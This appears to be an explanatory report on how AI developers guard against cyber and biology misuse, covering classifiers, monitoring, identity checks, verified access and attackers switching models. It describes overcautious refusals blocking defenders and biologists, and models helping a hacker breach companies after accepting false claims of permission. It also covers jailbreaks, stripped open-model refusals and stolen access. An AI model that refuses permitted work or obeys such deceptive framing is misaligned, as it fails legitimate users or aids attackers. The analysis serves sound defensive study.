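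Strict safeguards also hinder honest users. People who test their employer's defences need the same kind of help as attackers, and Axios reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

A low response rate to test questions doesn't show what happens when a user lies. The best evidence on that comes from OALABS, a group of security researchers who recovered the full logs of one hacker's AI agents. The hacker had put Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on someone else's server, and the owner found them and passed everything to OALABS. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he broke into at least 14 companies despite having little skill. He often gave only vague instructions and left the agents to find weaknesses, write the code to exploit them and collect the data.

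*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in more than 1,000 sessions with a hacker, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The models generally accepted his claim that the work was legitimate. Most of the flags came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which an honest tester would have no reason to ask. Even those flags delayed him only briefly, though the logs don't show whether he ever made any money.

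These figures don't mean the models missed 99% of his misuse. Some sessions were harmless, including one in which he had Claude edit his résumé, and the server's logs wouldn't show anything Anthropic or OpenAI noticed. Both models date from late 2025. Still, the evidence comes from the attacker's own files, so neither developer could choose which parts to publish.

Cisco's security researchers studied AI logs that several other hackers had accidentally left exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), models that at first refused a request often complied once the user claimed to have permission. Novices in that study struggled to do more than build their tools, so the OALABS hacker may have been unusually successful for someone of his ability.

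### Why intent is the hard part

Companies pay security testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. A tester and a criminal may run the same programs against the same kind of server, but only the tester has the owner's permission, which is recorded in a contract that isn't part of the conversation with the model. OpenAI's rules treat dual-use security work as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond it. A model can't tell whether any of these conditions applies from the code it is asked to write.

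Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from criminal hacking without additional context. This is true of a single request, but a user's whole history often supplies some of that context. The OALABS hacker asked what stolen data was worth and kept stolen copies of other people's Claude installations. Someone who saw all of this together would have had little doubt that he was a criminal. But when he used an agent copied from a software developer's computer, Anthropic could have mistaken his activity for the developer's.

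In biology, too, a request to isolate a toxin could come from a drug company or a poisoner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Nick Biasini of Cisco had hoped to find more protection in the hackers' logs, but he told Axios that the models were "in a tough spot" because they also have to help people whose job is to find flaws. OALABS opposes broader refusals because it thinks they would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can turn to older or less restrictive models.

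### Classifiers

Someone who gets the main model to help still has to get past the classifier, usually a smaller AI model that the developer can retrain separately. But the classifier works from the same text, so it has no more evidence of what the user intends.

Anthropic trains its biology classifier on examples based on a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow. When the classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Honest users still get an answer this way, and malicious users may too, though Anthropic expects the answer to be less useful.

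Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that it had not yet developed cyber safeguards robust enough for a general release of its Mythos-class models, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It said the main challenge was making them both strong and precise. Anthropic was able to release Fable 5, which is based on Mythos 5, largely by giving up precision. At launch, the model's safeguards blocked dual-use security work and almost all biology questions. Anthropic admitted at the time that they were "stricter than would be ideal", and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers.

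Anthropic later rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Anthropic confirmed that month that Fable still blocked professional biology and drug development.

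In the biological cases that Anthropic published in September, the classifiers on its other models blocked some of the work but let a good deal through, partly by design.

Misuse is even harder to detect because it is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000,000 conversations about biology with a model are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would catch 19 harmful conversations and flag about 5,000 harmless ones.

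- Harmful conversations flagged: 95% of 20, which is 19.
- Innocent conversations flagged: 0.5% of 999,980, which is about 5,000.
- Share of flags that are right: 19 out of about 5,019, which is just under 0.4%.

The classifier in this example misses only one harmful conversation, but its flags are nearly always wrong because innocent conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 50,000 to one. Even if the developer cut false alarms by 90%, only 19 of 519 flags (less than 4%) would be correct.

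How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. Passing 5,000 innocent conversations to a weaker model is a nuisance, but banning 5,000 innocent people would be much worse. If a second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave 18 harmful conversations and about 25 innocent ones flagged, so roughly 42% of the remaining flags would be right. But if the first classifier wrongly flagged a vaccine researcher's question, a second one that read the same text probably would too, so a useful second check needs a different kind of information.

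### Monitoring and bans

Account monitoring lets a developer look at many conversations together, at how fast and at what hours an account is used, and at its links to other accounts. The developer can then investigate and ban the user, which a refusal doesn't do.

Monitoring takes time, so it often limits the damage from misuse rather than preventing it. When Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in September 2025, the attackers were already at work, and they succeeded against a small number of their targets. Anthropic also describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters stole an API key, a kind of password that lets software use a paid account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

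Monitoring for misuse also reduces users' privacy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers of its Mythos models must let the company keep their data for 30 days by default so it can check for misuse. A bank may not want an outside company to hold details of flaws in its software. Anthropic exempts some customers and is developing a system that would keep the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

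Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which is the best evidence that these layers work together. Every cyber case in its September 2026 report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which have weaker safeguards.

This absence is stronger evidence if Anthropic was likely to notice such misuse. It caught capable attackers on its other models, including Russian spies, so its investigators can find people who are trying to hide. They also found one case of illicit distillation involving Fable or a Mythos-class model, in which someone used the model's answers to train another model. But anyone skilled enough to defeat Fable's classifiers may also be good at avoiding the monitoring.

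Attackers had fewer chances to misuse these models, too. Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted organisations, and Fable was public for only the last few months of the period covered by the September report. Some attackers may have looked at Fable, found it troublesome and stayed with Opus because it was good enough. The finding is therefore fairly good evidence that cyber misuse of Fable and Mythos was rare, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether the safeguards reduced the total number of attacks.

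### Identity checks

Anthropic now requires some users to prove who they are with a physical passport, driving licence or similar document, and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Businesses also have to give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie images, and Anthropic says it doesn't use them to train its models.

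OpenAI similarly checks individuals who want its restricted cyber abilities, using a government document and the sort of "know your customer" check that banks use. Since September 1, 2026, it has also required them to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey depends on a physical device, so a thief can't use the account with just a stolen password.

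These checks should make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and they give investigators somebody to look for. They don't reveal what a user intends to do. They also fail if an attacker uses somebody else's account after its owner has passed the check. The OALABS hacker, for example, used a Claude installation that had belonged to a software developer, who would presumably have passed.

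This is why measures against theft matter as much as the passport. Organisations in Anthropic's programme for security professionals must replace their API keys at least every seven days. A similar rule could have cut the ShinyHunters affiliates' three weeks of access to one, unless they had also stolen the new key. From December 15, the programme's entry tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

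TechRadar reports concern that companies could store the data from people's identity documents and use it for other purposes. The checks also exclude anyone without a valid physical document, since Anthropic doesn't accept digital or temporary paper IDs. Neither company seems to have published figures on how much misuse the checks prevent.

### Verified access

Verified access makes the classifier's task easier. The developer can block a whole topic, such as writing exploits, for the general public, so the classifier only has to recognise the topic, which is much easier than recognising a user's intention. People who need the blocked ability then apply for access, and the developer judges them on evidence from outside the conversation, such as their employer, qualifications and previous work.

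In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 chosen organisations, while OpenAI invited security professionals to apply and gave stronger abilities to those who passed stricter checks, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes. Their approaches have since become more similar. OpenAI divided its programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers in August, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. Both companies also run programmes for biologists.

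| Programme | Who can get access | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals for defensive work on several models, but normally not on the strongest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and special cyber models, the newest of which needs separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, including on Mythos 5.2 |
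| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | Legitimate biological work on its main models |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations | A specialised life sciences model |
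| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards |

The requirements rise with the risk. For Red Team Access, an organisation must vouch for its security controls, including background checks on staff, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an institution needs a research purpose that fits its mission and a named person responsible for insider threats. Members must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Such rules make sense because a vetted institution can still employ someone who wants to do harm.

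Approved users still face some restrictions. In Daybreak Blue, a tier for defenders who have passed checks, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to only 2% of the advanced requests, though these went beyond the tier's main purpose. Anthropic also warns approved users that its classifiers may block some permitted work.

There is little direct evidence that verified access prevents attacks. Anthropic has found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos, and it describes a criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies without reaching the unreleased Claude model it wanted. Both reports are encouraging, but the broader programmes are only months old, and a member who quietly misused access might look like any other tester. The main argument for verified access is that the alternatives are worse. If a developer can't infer intent from text and doesn't check who is asking, it has to either refuse honest professionals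 or help some criminals.

Anthropic has also tried selling a model's output without giving customers direct access to the model. It argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is highest when a user can direct a model freely. Customers of its Claude Security product can have a Mythos model scan their code and suggest repairs, but can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic therefore has much less need to judge a customer's intent, because a repair is far less useful to a criminal than direct use of the model.

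### Who gets shut out

The main objection to verified access is that it favours large, established organisations in countries the developer trusts. Individuals can apply only for the lowest cyber tiers, and Daybreak Blue alone doesn't reduce how often GPT-6.2 Astra refuses their requests. A small security firm without recognised credentials can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it must be at least a year old, employ at least two certified testers and show recent work for a client. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.

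Small laboratories may find it harder still. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" with service agreements, and OpenAI weighs their biosafety and security controls. The company concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. A university with a compliance office can handle the paperwork much more easily than a start-up with five scientists.

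Foreign applicants' eligibility may also depend on their government. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says the company considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could compel an organisation to share its access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions.

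One reason for these restrictions is that a programme open to any genuine laboratory would have admitted many of the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases, most of whom worked at real institutions. But a hospital in an excluded country has done nothing wrong, and it faces the same criminals as a hospital in London but has weaker tools to defend itself. The objection is therefore strongest for cyber defence.

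Some people who are denied access to a model could still benefit from work that others do with it. Anthropic now accepts applications from security firms that want to use Claude for their customers, as long as the customers receive only reviewed work and never prompt the model. A small hospital could get its software checked this way without passing the stricter tests itself, if an approved firm serves its country at a price it can afford. This works less well for research biologists, who often need to see one result before they know what to ask next.

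## When one developer refuses, do malicious actors turn to another source?

Some blocked attackers switch to another tool, supplier or method, sometimes within days. This is called displacement, and it means that a blocked attack can't always be counted as prevented. Blocking still has an effect, because some attackers give up, and those who switch may end up with a slower, weaker or riskier option.

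A developer that bans an account sees the misuse stop on its own service but sees little of what the user does next, so it can overestimate how much misuse the ban prevented. Outsiders can make the opposite mistake, because they mostly hear about the attackers who found another way. People who give up on a crime seldom leave a record of it.

### A simple formula

The following formula is only an illustration, but it shows which quantities matter. Suppose that safeguards block a share b of the misuse of a model, that a share d of the blocked misuse moves elsewhere, and that the substitute is r times as effective as the original. Then:

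Fall in misuse = b × (1 − d × r)

If b = 0.8, d = 0.9 and r = 0.7, and the model would otherwise have contributed to 100 units of harm, the safeguards block 80 units, of which 72 move elsewhere. At 70% effectiveness, those 72 become about 50. Adding the 20 units that the safeguards missed gives a total of about 70, so harm falls by about 30%.

The result depends heavily on r. At r = 0.5, where the substitute is half as good as the original, misuse falls by 44%. At r = 0.9 it falls by only 15%, and at r = 1 by 8%, entirely because some people gave up. Blocking would increase misuse if r rose above about 1.1, which could happen if an attacker who had put up with frequent refusals found a model that never refuses.

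It also matters whether d counts people or harm. Suppose a developer blocks 100 hackers. The ten most skilled, who cause 90% of the harm, switch to another model, and the other 90 give up. The block has then moved 10% of the hackers but 90% of the harm. Nobody seems to have measured b, d or r for real attacks, so the evidence can only suggest whether they are high or low.

### Other companies' models

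The simplest option for a malicious actor whom one model refuses is to switch to another commercial model with weaker safeguards. The best-documented example involves a company rather than a hacker. Anthropic says that employees of Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, tried to use Claude Fable's answers on hacking problems to improve their own model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and the employees eventually gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

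This is Anthropic's account of a competitor, but it is unusually direct evidence because it covers the failed attempt, the switch and the reason for it. The switch doesn't seem to have held Z.ai back much, since its next model, GLM-5.3, was very good at hacking. Nobody outside the company knows whether Fable's answers would have made it even better.

The research platform had automated the same switch, so biology requests that Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead. The researcher planning experiments on a dangerous pathogen apparently settled for Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks gave much less help. Displacement happened in both cases, but r was probably much lower in the second.

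Other closed models have weaknesses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many topics) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed model's developer can fix such weaknesses once somebody reports them, so an attacker who relies on one may soon have to switch to another source again.

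### Open-weight models

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model from someone who has already downloaded it. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

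The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reported more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. The two evaluations are compatible if SaferAI's tasks also left out any mention of malicious intent, as a competent attacker would.

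Refusals matter less on an open model because users can remove them. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of doing so for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Most people don't need to pay that, because thousands of altered copies of open models are already available to download, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tests in which simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which gains from that comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open models.

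An open model's value as a substitute is therefore limited mostly by its ability. The table compares open and closed models on hacking tests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, and Vonk reports Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3. The figures for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, come from the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Open model | Test | Open model's result | Closed model's result | Ratio |
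|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Developing browser exploits (share of points) | 21% | GPT-5.5: 41% | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Difficult hacking puzzles | 39% | Claude Opus 4.8: 48% | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Complete browser exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts | 0.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | Taking control of open-source programs | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Exploit tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | Best closed models: 20 of 41 on average | 0 |

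The value of r depends on what the attacker is trying to do, so these ratios do not measure it. Most attackers that the NCSC has seen exploit familiar weaknesses, and a good open model may do that about as well as the best closed one, which would put r close to 1. Against a well-defended target, a slightly weaker model may fail completely, which would put r close to 0.

Small differences can also add up over a long attack. If a substitute is 90% as likely to succeed at each of ten steps, it is about 35% as likely to complete all ten. An attacker can offset this by trying again, which is quick in hacking but may take weeks in a biology laboratory. For the same drop in quality, switching to a substitute probably hinders someone making a biological weapon more than it hinders a hacker.

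The GLM-5.3 rows also compare a new open model with a closed model that was already five months old. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

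### Resellers and stolen access

A blocked attacker can also get back into the same model through a reseller or a stolen account. The tool is then as good as before, so r can be close to 1. This route gets around bans, location rules and identity checks, but it is much less effective against a strong classifier, because the requests still reach the same model, which can still refuse them.

Anthropic describes a supply chain for this access. Thieves find many API keys and login tokens in public code, apps and websites where companies have exposed them by mistake, and steal others from infected computers. Several criminal groups now seek only AI access. They often sell it through brokers to resellers, who use each key until its allowance runs out, then replace it.

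The buyers include attackers and ordinary people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. A criminal with a stolen key can sell it, or use it to run their own work at the owner's expense and make that work look like the owner's. Some attackers use stolen keys without buying them, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did when they ran their attacks with a victim's key. The Russian-speaking group that wanted an unreleased Claude model did the same with keys to several companies' models, all taken from one AI vendor, so a ban by one developer would have been only a minor inconvenience.

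Large buyers can prepare for bans. Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says the Chinese company Alibaba was using to train its own models on Claude's answers. The operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Few criminals could maintain thousands of spare accounts, but a reseller can do it for them and spread the cost across its customers.

The size of this trade is weaker evidence of displacement than it seems. Criminals would steal keys even if no model refused requests, because a stolen key is free and hides who is using it. A case shows displacement only if a developer blocked the actor and the actor then moved to another source, as in the Z.ai and Alibaba cases. Neither case was an attack on a computer network, and there is much less public evidence of hackers switching because a developer blocked them.

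### What switching costs the attacker

Switching to an open-source model can save an attacker money. GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as the leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). An attacker who prefers a closed model presumably thinks its quality or convenience is worth the extra cost.

Refusal more reliably causes delay, because an attacker has to find a substitute, connect it to their other tools and learn where it fails. The delay can be short. The operators of the biology platform were back on Claude within days of being banned. A few days hardly matter to a research programme that lasts years, but they could give an extortionist's victim time to repair the flaw or replace the stolen password.

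Buyers on the black market also risk being cheated. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' own Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Some resellers keep copies of conversations and sell them to AI companies as training material, so a criminal who plans an attack through one may leave a record with strangers. Such fraud lowers r and probably deters some buyers.

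### States, gangs and individuals

An intelligence service should find it easiest to switch. It can hire engineers to run a large open model on its own computers, and has good reason to, since a commercial service keeps logs. But Russian spies and a Chinese state-sponsored group both used Claude, and the Russians built much of their operation around it. They must have found it better or more convenient than what they could run themselves. Blocking them therefore hinders them, though it probably only delays the operation and makes it somewhat less effective.

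A ransomware or extortion group mainly needs the substitute to pay for itself. The group that later pursued the unreleased Claude model had tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. Stripping the refusals from an open model costs $1,200, which is trivial by comparison. Such groups also have little need for the best model as long as stolen passwords and old flaws keep working. Their d and r are probably both high for routine attacks.

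Lone individuals vary the most. The French-speaking hacktivist wrote a program to find exposed keys, so he or she hardly needed a budget. The unskilled hacker in the OALABS logs would lose more from a weaker model, because he couldn't correct its mistakes. Someone like him is also less likely to get a large open model running, and more likely to pay for a fake version of Claude.

In a hypothetical case where b is 0.8 for everyone, an attacker who, when blocked, switches 95% of the time to a tool 95% as good does only about 8% less harm. One who switches half the time to a tool half as good does 60% less. The same safeguard could be nearly useless against a government and quite effective against an amateur. In practice b would vary too, since skilled attackers are better at disguising their requests.

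### What defenders lose

When an attacker moves to a model on their own computer, no AI company sees what they do next. Anthropic could warn victims, inform governments and publish the attackers' internet addresses because the attackers had used Claude. The formula leaves out this loss of information. The loss is a reason for a developer to learn what it can about a serious attacker before closing the account, although the attacker keeps getting help from the model in the meantime.

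Attackers who leave Claude for another company's online service may unknowingly still be using Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic could see what these customers were doing, and one of them was working with data from a Russian defence agency. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately doesn't send requests that a company could forward.

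Refusals also send defenders to other models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, turned to GLM-5.2 for help against an attacker after a commercial model refused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face also has engineers who can deploy a large open model during an attack, while a hospital facing the same refusal may not.

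## Has restraint reduced the misuse of other dangerous tools?

Researchers haven't measured displacement in AI, but in some older fields they have counted crimes or attacks before and after someone cut off access to the tools used to commit them. Most of these restrictions helped somewhat, though often only for a few weeks or months.

### Ordinary crime

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly after measures that make a particular crime harder, such as better locks or street lighting. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of such measures and found 102 that let them look for side effects. Those 102 contained 574 separate checks, such as whether burglaries had risen in the next neighbourhood.

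Signs of displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, the opposite happened and crime also fell where the measure didn't apply, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The amount of crime that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American research centre.

The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, whereas d in the displacement formula is the share of blocked crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and it recommends using the numbers as a general guide. An evaluator who checks the next street can also miss a burglar who has moved across the city or taken up fraud.

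Displacement is probably more common with AI, because a hacker can easily switch to another model, while a burglar who has to travel further and learn an unfamiliar area may not bother. The review is still good evidence that blocked crime doesn't always move elsewhere.

### Paid denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters are a closer parallel to AI misuse than burglary is, because they give unskilled people an ability they would otherwise lack, and their customers can look for another supplier online.

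In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, tracked the effects using four sets of attack data and the visitor logs of the seized addresses. Twenty-five of the booters came back, half of them within 19 hours, but their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the fall.

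In May 2023 police seized 13 more addresses. All 11 booters behind them returned, and the seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. If so, the second wave mostly affected operators who were prepared to rebuild.

An earlier operation, in December 2018, temporarily reduced attacks. Collier, Thomas and colleagues calculated in *Booting the Booters* that attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks, while Vu and colleagues estimated that they recovered in about six weeks.

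The closest parallel to restraint by an AI developer is the closure of a marketplace. In October 2016, the owner of HackForums, a large hacking forum, shut the section where booters found customers after a phone call with an FBI agent. The closure reduced attacks worldwide for 13 weeks, according to Collier and colleagues, even though customers could still find booters elsewhere. Some users moved to a new forum, which had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018.

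### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security testers use to control computers they have been allowed to break into. Criminals used unauthorised copies of older versions to spread ransomware. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes a campaign against these copies, which began in April 2023. It was run by Microsoft, the program's maker Fortra and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about threats. A court order let the three organisations alert internet providers, who could then cut the criminals off from their victims' computers, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

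Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies of the tool observed fell by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners seized more than 200 web addresses. In a police operation that ended in July 2024, investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the authorities and providers took down 593 of them.

Independent counts of the servers that attackers use to control infected computers are less favourable. The table compares figures for Cobalt Strike and Sliver, a free open-source program that does much the same job, from Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious activity online.

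| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 4,013 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 4,232 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 5,284 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 5,355 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 4,118 |

Misuse of Cobalt Strike fell by 41% in early 2024, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024). But Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2025) shows a 12% rise in the second half of that year, just after the police operation, and Spamhaus counted a further 10% rise in early 2025, when Fortra was announcing its 80% reduction. Both companies' figures may be right, because one copy can run many servers and Fortra doesn't explain how it counted copies. Spamhaus helped police with the operation, according to Britain's National Crime Agency, so it has no obvious reason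 to play down the results. Cobalt Strike still makes up about half of the offensive security tools that Recorded Future detected, according to its *2025 Year in Review*.

The large fall came only in the first half of 2026, when Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) recorded 68% fewer Cobalt Strike servers and 58% more Sliver servers. Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers and Sliver gained 1,104, so criminals could have replaced nearly half of the lost servers with Sliver, which is free. The total for the two programs fell by 23%, while control servers of all kinds fell by 30%, so the campaign may not have reduced attacks at all. Spamhaus leaves open whether the campaign or a change of tactics drove criminals away from Cobalt Strike.

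Displacement can't explain all of Sliver's growth, since both Sliver and Cobalt Strike were gaining servers in early 2025. Other trackers also disagree about the timing. The *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (Penny, Igoe and colleagues, 2025) showed Cobalt Strike falling and Sliver rising in 2024.

Of these cases, Cobalt Strike is probably the most like AI. It is a dual-use product, and its maker, Fortra, wants to serve honest testers and exclude criminals. Anyone can get a free substitute, which plays much the same role as an open-weight model. But Fortra had a harder task than the developer of a closed model, because the unauthorised copies were already running on other people's servers.

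### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame is an international police campaign against services that help criminals infect computers, steal passwords and spread ransomware. In its first action, in May 2024, police seized over 100 servers and blocked more than 2,000 web addresses. They took down another 300 servers a year later.

Uren reports that several of the services came back: SystemBC within three months, Bumblebee within about five and DanaBot within six. DanaBot's operators had rebuilt their control system on Tor, a network that hides where servers are, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025).

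The password-stealing service Lumma also recovered after authorities seized 2,300 web addresses in a separate action in May 2025. SecurityWeek reports that hundreds of new control addresses appeared within weeks. Recorded Future found that competitors, particularly Vidar, had partly filled the gap. *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Lumma's activity was surging again by February 2026.

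The police operations still caused problems for criminals. Rhadamanthys, another password stealer, gained customers when police disrupted its rivals, but police took it down too in November 2025, and its customers had to spend time rebuilding their attacks around something else. Uren cites the security company Proofpoint, which found that such operations make criminals distrust one another and that some sellers have become stricter about whom they sell to. This strictness probably hurts newcomers most, because they have no reputation.

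Spamhaus counted 14,248 control servers in the first half of 2024, when Operation Endgame began, and 14,952 in the first half of 2026, with a peak of more than 21,000 in between. These figures show no lasting decline, though there might have been more servers without the operation. Like resellers of AI access, the services are intermediaries that criminals can replace, but only with some trouble and some risk of fraud.

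### Biopreparat

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, keeping only defensive research. The country lost relatively little by this, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not provide for inspectors.

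The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug industry and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments became suspicious, especially after anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West began to understand the programme's scale only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

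American restraint therefore didn't stop the Soviet Union from making weapons, and the treaty gave other governments no reliable way to find out. The lack of inspections also made American restraint less convincing. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were still making weapons in secret, and nobody could prove them wrong.

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and might have expanded its programme even if the United States had kept its own. Nixon's decision removed weapons that someone could have used, stolen or released by accident. We can't tell how many other countries stayed out of the field because the United States had left it.

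In AI, the nearest equivalent is a government that trains its own models regardless of what foreign developers do. A mutual promise to hold back would be hard to trust if neither side could check whether the other was complying.

### Pauses in influenza research

Scientists have sometimes paused dangerous research voluntarily. In 2011 research teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin reported versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which raised fears of an accident or deliberate misuse. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they later extended to about a year. The laboratories seem to have kept to it. But journals published both teams' results during the pause, so it delayed further experiments but did not keep the existing results secret.

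In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This halted 21 projects, although officials later allowed 10 to continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review proposals individually, so some work that had stopped for up to three years could resume.

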